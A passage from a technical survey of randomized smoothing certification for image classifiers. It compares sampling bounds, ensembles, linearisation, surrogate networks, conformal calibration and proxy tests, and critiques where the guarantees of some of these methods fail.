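The term log log t is the price of being allowed to stop at any time, and Voráček shows that no confidence sequence can have a better rate. If p_A differs from the required value by Δ, the program therefore needs on the order of (log(1/α) + log log(1/Δ))/Δ² draws, and it doesn't need to know Δ. The betting version has log t in place of log log t, but does slightly better at practical sample sizes. In Voráček's tests, the first construction computed a new bound each time the number of draws had grown by 10%, not each time it had doubled. The table gives the average number of draws needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image reaches the target, with σ = 1:

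| Target radius | Four stages (Horváth and colleagues) | Checks at 10% steps | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

The gain depends on the network. After retraining, the betting method needed 2,206 draws at radius 0.5 and the four stages needed 4,150. These savings apply to checking whether the guarantee holds at a given radius. A user who wants the largest radius at which it holds for an image must still keep drawing.

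### Dividing the error budget among classes

The radius formula with a separate p_B can certify a larger radius than the simple formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A), but it needs bounds on both p_A and p_B whose combined failure probability is at most α. The cautious choice is to bound every class and allow each bound a failure probability of α/K, where K is the number of classes. On ImageNet, with α = 0.001, that is one in a million per class.

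Delattre and colleagues reduce the number of bounds by grouping the classes. From a first batch of 100 draws, they take the top class, the runner-up, and a group containing everything else. As long as the group has more hits than the runner-up, they move its most frequent class out and bound it separately. Suppose the counts are 45 for A, 20 for B, and 10, 8, 7, 5 and 5 for five others. The group starts with 35 hits, so the classes with 10 and 8 move out, which leaves 17 hits in the group. There are now five bounds instead of 1,000, each with a budget of α/5. A second, larger batch supplies the counts for these bounds. The procedure usually ended with three to five bounds.

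If 10,000 further draws with σ = 0.5 return A 4,500 times and B 2,000 times, the certified radius is 0.147 with 1,000 bounds and 0.155 with five. Exact probabilities of 0.45 and 0.2 would give 0.179, while the simple formula, which uses one bound, certifies nothing. When all 10,000 draws return A, one bound gives the largest radius, 3.20σ, compared with 3.16σ for three and 2.99σ for 1,000. Delattre and colleagues find the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where their method stays close to whichever alternative is better.

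Voráček instead divides α between two bounds, a lower one for A and an upper one for the most frequent other class, which gives a radius of 0.157 in the example. The most frequent other class has at least as many hits as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high as the runner-up's would be. If a separate first batch has already fixed A, only two events can cause a false certificate, and α/2 for each is enough. Delattre and colleagues call this division of α an error and give a counterexample in which intervals at level α/2 fail too often, but the radius doesn't require every class's interval to be correct. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, Voráček found that using a separate p_B raised the average certified radius from 0.50 to 0.61.

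### Bounding the margin directly

Two separate bounds allow for bad luck in both counts at once. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* puts a single bound on the margin between the classes instead. For hard smoothing, it searches all pairs (p_A, p_B) for the smallest margin that could still produce a lead as large as the observed one with probability α. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy from 77.4% to 78.0% at a margin of 0.5, and from 58.2% to 61.4% at 2.5. (The margin here is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which is the radius divided by σ/2.)

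The paper also reports 53.8% at every margin from 3 to 4.5, where the standard bounds certify nothing. A valid bound could not gain this much. When all draws agree, giving one bound all of α instead of half raises the largest possible margin only slightly, for example from 2.90 to 3.00 with 100 draws.

For soft smoothing, the method subtracts the highest other score from A's score on each noisy copy and computes one confidence sequence for the average difference. This is sound because the average of the highest other score is at least as large as the highest average score of any other class. With σ = 0.5 and 100 draws, certified accuracy rose from 40.0% to 41.9% at an average difference of 0.1, and from 6.6% to 9.2% at 0.6. With 500 draws, the gains were mostly below one percentage point.

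A second version for soft smoothing has larger reported gains but is not sound. It applies Φ⁻¹ to each score and then averages, whereas the theorem applies Φ⁻¹ to the average score. Suppose a two-class network gives class A a score of 0.999 on one side of a flat boundary through x and 0.3 on the other. Averaging the transformed scores gives a radius of 1.28σ, but the smoothed prediction changes at a distance of 0.56σ. The paper replaces Φ⁻¹ with a truncated series, which lowers the radius, but with five terms it is still 0.72σ.

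### Averaging several networks

Horváth and colleagues increase p_A itself by using an ensemble as the base classifier. They train k networks that differ only in their random seeds and average their raw scores. Noise in the input shifts the scores of each network somewhat differently, so the shifts partly cancel. If the shifts in different networks have correlation ζ, averaging multiplies their variance by

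(1 + ζ(k − 1))/k,

which approaches ζ as k grows.

Suppose A's lead over the only other class varies under the noise like a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Then p_A = Φ(1) = 0.841 and the radius is σ. Averaging ten networks with ζ = 0.4 reduces the variance to 0.46 and the standard deviation to 0.68, which raises p_A to 0.93 and the radius to 1.47σ. Averaging helps only if the mean lead is positive. If the networks tend to favour a wrong class, averaging makes the ensemble choose that class more often.

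For one CIFAR-10 image, Horváth and colleagues calculated that using 50 networks instead of one would increase the expected radius by 191%, while using 50 times as many draws with one network would increase it by only 28%. More draws only bring the bound closer to the existing p_A. Across the test images with σ = 0.5, an ensemble of ten networks trained on noisy images had an average certified radius of 0.648, compared with 0.535 for one network. The gain was smaller, from 0.708 to 0.756, with a training method that already made predictions more consistent under noise.

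An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much computation per draw as a single network. Two measures offset this when the target radius is known. One is the four-stage sampling described above. The other is a shortcut that runs the five most accurate networks first and skips the rest if all five agree. The shortcut is part of the base classifier, so the certificate covers it. Together, the two measures made certification 67 times faster at a radius of 0.25 with σ = 0.25, and 12 times faster at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.5. In both cases, certifying the ensemble was therefore faster than certifying a single network with 100,000 draws.

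### Input-specific budgets and reuse

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, estimate p_A roughly from 1,000 pilot draws, then look up the smallest sample size that should reduce the certified radius by at most a chosen amount. On 500 ImageNet images with σ = 1 and a permitted reduction of 0.05, this cut the time from 962 minutes to 250. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image received the same 26,000 draws. Most of the extra draws go to images with p_A close to 1, where they lengthen the radius most. However, the algorithm uses the pilot draws both to pick the class and to compute the final bound, which violates the assumptions of the Clopper–Pearson formula. Using the pilot draws only to choose the class and the sample size would restore the guarantee, but would require about 1,000 more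 draws per image.

A simpler option is to use fewer draws for every image and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, estimate that n draws retain a fraction 1 − 1.64z/√n of the average radius, where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. That is 95% for 10,000 draws and 84% for 1,000. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the measured averages were 0.501 and 0.430, a loss of 14%. On ImageNet, the same reduction in draws lowered the average radius by 18% to 30%. The formula is an approximation, so it can be used to plan a sample size but not to issue a certificate. Their algorithm also chooses the class and bounds p_A from the same batch, so it needs CERTIFY's separate first batch for choosing the class. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the analysis to models that process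 both images and text.

Reuse helps when a developer compresses a network that already has certificates, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, carry the old certificates over with few new draws. If the two networks classify at most a share ζ of the noisy copies differently, the new p_A is at least the old one minus ζ. 1,000 draws with no difference are enough to show that ζ is below 0.008, even with only half of α. The largest speed-up was 4.1-fold. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) reports speed-ups of only 0.94 to 1.68 times for its version, so reuse can also be slower than starting again.

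### Quantum amplitude estimation

A quantum computer could in theory reduce the number of classifier calls from about 1/ε² to about 1/ε for an error of ε. Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing*, work this out for inputs made of bits, with noise that flips each bit at random:

1. Prepare a quantum state that contains all 2^n noisy versions of the n bits at once. Each version has an amplitude, a number whose square is the version's probability.
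2. Run the classifier on this state and reverse the sign of every version that it assigns to class 1. The total probability of these versions is p₁ = sin²θ for some angle θ.
3. Combine the sign reversal with a reflection about the starting state. Each repetition rotates the state by 2θ.
4. Measure θ with phase estimation, a standard quantum procedure. Each extra "counting qubit" gives one more binary digit and doubles the number of calls.

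The saving assumes a quantum computer that can run the whole classifier as a quantum circuit, about as fast as an ordinary computer runs it. The noise must also take only finitely many values. An earlier proposal approximated Gaussian noise by a grid, but a lower bound on the probability computed with grid noise is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true p_A.

Wollschläger and colleagues only simulated the algorithm on ordinary hardware. They tested it on handwritten digits with noise confined to 17 pixels, graphs with six nodes, and film reviews in which the noise removed some of eight to ten neutral words. They computed the classifier's answer for every noisy version in advance and loaded the answers into the simulation, rather than building the classifiers as quantum circuits. The exact probabilities were therefore already available. On the digits, N quantum calls corresponded to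 about N^1.92 classical ones, close to the predicted N², but the quantum method still had the larger error at the sizes tested. With seven counting qubits and a failure probability of 0.001, the algorithm makes about 15,000 calls because it repeats the measurement roughly 120 times.

### The cap remains

With n draws, the ordinary Clopper–Pearson radius cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), even if every draw returns A. Better intervals and stopping rules barely change this limit. Let q = Φ(r/σ) be the probability needed to certify a radius r. A network with p_A just below q returns A on all n draws with probability close to qⁿ, but a valid method may certify it at radius r with probability at most α. After n draws of A, the method can therefore certify r with probability at most α/qⁿ. To be sure of certifying a network that always returns A, it needs qⁿ ≤ α. For α = 0.001, this means at least 40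 draws for a radius of σ, 301 for 2σ and 5,114 for 3σ.

Voráček's randomized bound reaches this limit exactly. With 100,000 draws, it certifies a perfect network at 4σ in 2.4% of runs, while the ordinary bound never does. Accepting a 10% chance of failing to certify a perfect network would lower the required numbers of draws by only about 1.5%.

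## Can the integral be approximated without sampling the network?

With α = 0.001, sampling requires at least 40 noisy copies to certify a radius of σ, even if the network never errs. Other methods run the network only once or a few times. They calculate p_A from the network's derivatives or train a second network to predict it.

Such an estimate gives a valid radius only after we subtract a proven bound on its error, even if the error is usually small.

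### Treating the network as linear

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* relies on the fact that a linear map turns Gaussian noise into Gaussian noise. The method works as follows:

1. Run the network once on x without noise. Record the features φ(x), which are the values that enter the last layer, and the matrix J of their derivatives with respect to the input.
2. Approximate the features of a noisy input x + ε by φ(x) + Jε. The class scores are then Gaussian. Their means μ_k are the ordinary scores at x, and their covariance follows from σ, J and the last layer's weights. (The method also treats these weights as slightly uncertain, which adds to the covariance.)
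3. Replace this Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random lists of K positive numbers that add up to 1, like lists of class probabilities. If v_k is the variance of score k, the parameter for class k is a_k = (1/v_k)(1 − 2/K + (e^(μ_k)/K²) × S), where S is the sum of e^(−μ_l) over all K classes l.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the class with the largest parameter has the largest entry. Compute a Clopper–Pearson bound from this count and use it as p_A in the radius formula.

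The draws in step 4 are fast because they don't involve the network. On a data-centre graphics card, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8, and an ImageNet image took 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. The speedup was larger on small devices. With SqueezeNet on a Raspberry Pi 4, the time per CIFAR-10 image fell from 691 seconds to 1.4, a factor of 494. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with its own graphics processor, the method was about 30 times faster than sampling.

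### Which errors does the bound cover?

The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts only for the randomness of the Dirichlet draws. With more draws, the bound converges to the probability that the class wins under the Dirichlet distribution. Steps 2 and 3 can make that probability differ from p_A.

The paper's validity theorem for step 3 bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the Gaussian scores after softmax and the Dirichlet distribution. The bound is a constant times the size of the score covariance, plus smaller terms, and the theorem assumes this covariance is small. The paper gives no numerical value for the constant, and the radius calculation doesn't use the bound. The proof also assumes that the Dirichlet parameters reproduce a given mean and covariance exactly. The parameters given by the formula in step 3 don't, and K parameters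 generally can't match a whole covariance matrix.

Step 3 can produce a false certificate even for a two-class linear classifier, where step 2 is exact. Let the scores at x be 1 for class A and −1 for class B, and let the noise move them in opposite directions, each with standard deviation 1. Then x lies at distance σ from the boundary, p_A is Φ(1) = 0.841, and the correct radius is σ. The formula gives Dirichlet parameters of 2.10 and 0.28, and A has the larger probability in 94% of draws from that distribution. This would certify a radius of about 1.6σ, well past the boundary. The error shrinks when the scores vary less. Drawing the Gaussian scores directly would avoid the error, also without running the network.

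No theorem in the paper bounds the error of step 2. The approximation φ(x) + Jε is a first-order Taylor expansion that the paper derives for noise of small length. With σ = 0.5, typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image has length 28, which is half the greatest possible distance between two such images.

For a ReLU network, the expansion at x is the affine function that the network computes on the linear region containing x. Linearising therefore extends this one function over the whole input space. For example, we can smooth the earlier two-ReLU network, with score s(x) = relu(x_1) + relu(x_2) − 1, at x = (−0.5, −0.5) with σ = 1. Both units are off there, so the derivatives are zero and the linearised score is −1 everywhere. This gives p(negative) = 1 and an infinite radius, which step 4 would reduce to about 3.8 with 100,000 Dirichlet draws. Summing over all four patterns gives the true p(negative),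 which is about 0.85 and certifies a radius of 1.04. The answer of g changes at a distance of about 1.16.

The theorem's bound on the Dirichlet error doesn't reveal this failure. The bound is close to zero because the linearised scores hardly vary in the example, but the linearisation error is large. A safe version would count only the probability that the noisy input stays in the region where both units are off. That probability is 0.48, which is below one half and therefore too low to certify the prediction.

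### What the experiments show about the error

The paper's own results suggest that this error is large in practice. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5:

| Method | Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Without noise | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Sampling | With noise | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Laplace-bridged | Without noise | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

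The first and last rows concern networks trained in the same way, and both methods are meant to bound the same probability, so the last row does not show an improvement in robustness, as the paper suggests. A radius of 1 requires p_A to be at least 0.977. With 100,000 draws, sampling would almost certainly have certified this radius for any image with p_A above 0.98, and it certified none. The Laplace-bridged values of p_A must therefore be too high for practically all of the 75.2% of images that the approximation certifies at this radius. At radius 0, sampling certifies a majority for the correct class on 8.4% of images, and the approximation does so on 85.4%. On ImageNet, the figures are 0.4% and 67.0%.

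Training with noise greatly raises the accuracy that sampling can certify, but it makes the Laplace-bridged results slightly worse. The paper attributes the decline to larger variation in the scores, which makes the Dirichlet approximation less accurate. For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius is the distance to the boundary. The method therefore roughly measures the distance to the boundary that f would have if it were linear. Networks trained only on clean images usually have adversarial examples much closer than that distance.

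### Learning to predict the probabilities

For a fixed base classifier, p_A depends only on x, so one can try to learn it from examples. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained a surrogate network to predict the share of noisy copies that the base classifier assigns to each class. To create the training data, they ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image, which took 180 to 190 hours. Training the surrogate took 70 minutes or less.

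To certify a new image, their program draws 100 noisy copies to find the class. It multiplies the surrogate's predicted share by 100,000 and puts the result into the binomial bound, as if it were a count of real draws. If the surrogate's top class differs from the sampled one, the program abstains. The method was nearly 600 times faster than drawing 100,000 copies, and the average certified radius was only 5% to 10% smaller.

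The bound is not valid here because it accounts only for random variation in a count, not for the surrogate's prediction errors. If the true p_A is 0.9 and the surrogate predicts 0.99, the program certifies a radius of 1.145 at σ = 0.5, while the true p_A supports only 0.64. Multiplying the prediction by a million instead of 100,000 would increase the radius further without adding information about the network. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate can overestimate the radius, but their method does not account for this.

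### Conformal calibration

Park and colleagues do make such an allowance in their system, RRISE. Their surrogate is a copy of the base classifier in which they retrain only the last layer. Its targets are class shares from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. They then apply conformal calibration, which uses errors on a sample of inputs to bound the error on the next one:

1. Take M images that played no part in training and come from the same source as the images the system will receive.
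2. For each image, note the surrogate's highest class probability q. Run the base classifier on noisy copies of the image to find a Clopper–Pearson lower bound b on the true probability of that class, with failure probability β.
3. Calculate each overshoot q − b and sort the results from smallest to largest. Let δ be the one in position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up.
4. For a new image, run only the surrogate and use q − δ in place of p_A.

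The new image comes from the same source, so its overshoot is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1. With M = 999 and γ = 0.05, δ is the 950th smallest overshoot, and the new image's overshoot exceeds δ with probability at most 50/1,000. The Clopper–Pearson bound can also fail, with probability at most β, so q − δ is a valid lower bound on p_A with probability at least 1 − β − γ. When this lower bound is valid and above one half, the surrogate's class is also g's class.

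This closes the gap between the prediction and the true p_A, provided the failure rate is acceptable. Park and colleagues' main results use β = 0.001 and γ = 0.249, a total failure rate of 25%. Lower rates need much larger values of δ. Since q can't exceed 1, δ also limits the radius:

| Failure rate | δ, CIFAR-10 | Largest radius (σ = 0.25) | δ, CIFAR-100 | Largest radius (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
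| 25% | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.57 | None |
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.76 | None |

Sampling with 10,000 draws can certify up to 0.80 at σ = 0.25 with a failure rate of only 0.1%.

Park and colleagues report that RRISE's certified accuracy is within 0.84 percentage points of sampling's on four image collections. On CIFAR-100, for example, it is 33.9%, compared with 34.8% for sampling. However, they report the same 33.9% at all four failure rates, including the two for which no image could be certified, so these figures evidently leave out δ. They indicate that the surrogate predicts well on the whole, but they don't measure how many images the calibrated method certifies.

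The offsets also show how wrong an uncalibrated surrogate can be. Park and colleagues trained one from random weights with Bhardwaj and colleagues' loss function. On CIFAR-100, it needed an offset of δ = 0.98 at a failure rate of 25%. For about a quarter of the calibration images, the surrogate assigned a probability near 1 to a class that f rarely returned under noise. The loss function only partly explains this error, because a surrogate trained from random weights with RRISE's own loss still needed an offset of 0.73.

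A surrogate is worthwhile only for systems that certify many images. Creating the targets for CIFAR-10 took 500 million evaluations of the base classifier, as many as certifying 50,000 images with 10,000 draws each. RRISE must certify about 200,000 images before it uses less total computation than methods that adapt the number of draws to the image.

### What a marginal guarantee permits

CERTIFY gives a per-input guarantee, meaning that for any fixed image, at most a fraction α of runs return a false certificate. The guarantee from conformal calibration is marginal, so it bounds the failure rate averaged over images and over the choice of calibration images.

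Suppose 4% of a system's images are hard, with a true p_A of 0.3, and the surrogate always predicts 0.99 for them. Every hard image then gets a false certificate, and a marginal guarantee with a 5% failure rate permits this. Running the program again doesn't help, because the surrogate is deterministic and repeats the error.

The errors also differ in size. In their comparison, Park and colleagues allowed a 25% failure rate for sampling too. With 10,000 draws, the sampled bound is then too high in up to a quarter of runs, but rarely by more than 0.01, whereas a surrogate's error can be of any size on the quarter of images where it fails.

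RRISE's guarantee also doesn't cover attacked images, because they don't come from the same source as the calibration images. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker may find a small perturbation that raises q. Certifying the clean image in advance doesn't solve this, because the certificate covers g but the system answers with the surrogate, whose class may change inside the certified ball. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring and recalibration when the inputs change, which may help with gradual drift but not with an attacker who adapts to each new calibration.

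Training images cannot supply a per-input guarantee either. The smoothing theorem uses a known value of p_A at one input to bound its value at nearby inputs. With σ = 0.5, a training image with p_A = 0.999 guarantees the same predicted class for inputs up to 1.55 away, but different photographs are normally much further apart.

### Approving an image with one noisy copy

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* obtains a marginal guarantee that does hold under attack. It fixes a radius r in advance and replaces the computationally heavy certificate with a proxy, a fast test that approves or rejects each image. The test adds noise to the image once, runs the network and approves the image if the predicted class's score is above a threshold.

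To set the threshold, the method first runs ordinary smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. It assumes an attacker could change the class of every image that smoothing can't certify at radius r. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves few enough of these images. The aim is to keep false approvals, where an attack has changed the class but the proxy still approves the input, to at most 5% of all inputs on average.

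An attacker could also try to raise the score that the proxy checks, but the noise limits this. If the proxy approves a clean image with probability β over the noise, then by the smoothing theorem it approves an attacked version within distance r with probability at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) + r/σ).

This formula is concave in β, so it also bounds the average over images. We can therefore compensate for attacks by calibrating to a rate of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) on clean images. With σ = 0.5, this rate is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.4% at r = 0.5. Only the clean images have to come from the same source as the calibration images.

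Rates this low require more calibration images because the method assumes, as a precaution, that the next image will be a false approval. It needs at least 244 images at r = 0.5 and about 1,200 at r = 0.75. The experiments used 200 to 500, so the proxy approved nothing at r = 0.75.

The predicted class still comes from a majority vote over 50 noisy copies, so each image takes 51 network evaluations instead of 2,000. On ImageNet with a 50-layer network and σ = 0.5, the results were:

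| Radius | Certified by sampling | Approved by proxy | Approved by proxy but not certified by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.3% |

The last column overstates the false approvals, since some of those images may be robust even though smoothing couldn't prove it. On CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack designed for smoothed classifiers, the measured rate was 0.7% at a radius of 0.12 and 0.3% at 0.25, also well below 5%.

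More computation during calibration makes the proxy less conservative. With 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image, a larger ImageNet model approved 49.8% of images at r = 0.5 instead of 37.5%. It also approved 38.9% at r = 0.75, a radius the basic version could not reach. A version that needs less computation takes both the class and the approval from a single noisy copy, but its guarantee covers that one random prediction rather than the majority vote.

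The guarantee is still marginal, and the errors are uneven. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, sampling could not certify 6% of the images that the proxy approved. The rate was 12% among approved images of cats and deer, and 10% to 11% among images whose scores were only slightly above the threshold. The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, so if the proxy approves 29% of them, the guarantee allows up to 17% of the approvals to be false.

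An attacker who chooses which clean images to send can concentrate on the vulnerable ones, so the 5% average no longer applies. Retrying also helps the attacker, because the system draws new noise for every query. If the proxy approves a given attacked image with probability 0.2, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 89%. With CERTIFY and α = 0.001, the probability that ten attempts produce a false certificate is at most 1%.

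### The case for weaker guarantees, and hybrids with sampling

The paper argues for accepting these risks because the proxy saves computation. Most inputs a system receives are clean, so certifying each one with thousands of evaluations is largely wasted effort, and unlabelled calibration images are easy to collect. The paper suggests using the proxy to audit large data sets, monitor robustness and process large volumes of content, where a few errors are tolerable. It reports that at r = 0.14, 48.5% of all images are both approved by the proxy and correctly classified. The best deterministic verifier it lists reaches 41.2%, but that verifier provides a guarantee for each input and the figure is for a different network.

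This argument is strongest when nobody is choosing inputs to cause failures. A defence against adversarial perturbations has to work on inputs an attacker picks, and a low average error rate is weak evidence of how it will perform on them.

Running the full sampling procedure on every image that the proxy rejects recovers some of the lost certificates. At r = 0.14, this hybrid raised the share of approved images to 72.4%, with an average of 829 evaluations per image. It saves less computation at larger radii because the proxy rejects more images, and at r = 0.5 it was only 1.3 times faster than sampling alone. The guarantee remains marginal because images that the proxy wrongly approves never reach the sampling stage. That is also why the hybrid approves slightly more images than the 70.1% that sampling can certify.

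Reversing the order, so that the system samples only images that pass the proxy filter, would keep the per-input guarantee because every certificate would come from fresh draws and the usual binomial bound. At r = 0.14 this would take roughly 1,150 evaluations per image and certify about 54% of images. Any approximation could serve as the filter, including a linearised network or an uncalibrated surrogate, because its errors could waste draws or miss certifiable images but could not create a false certificate.
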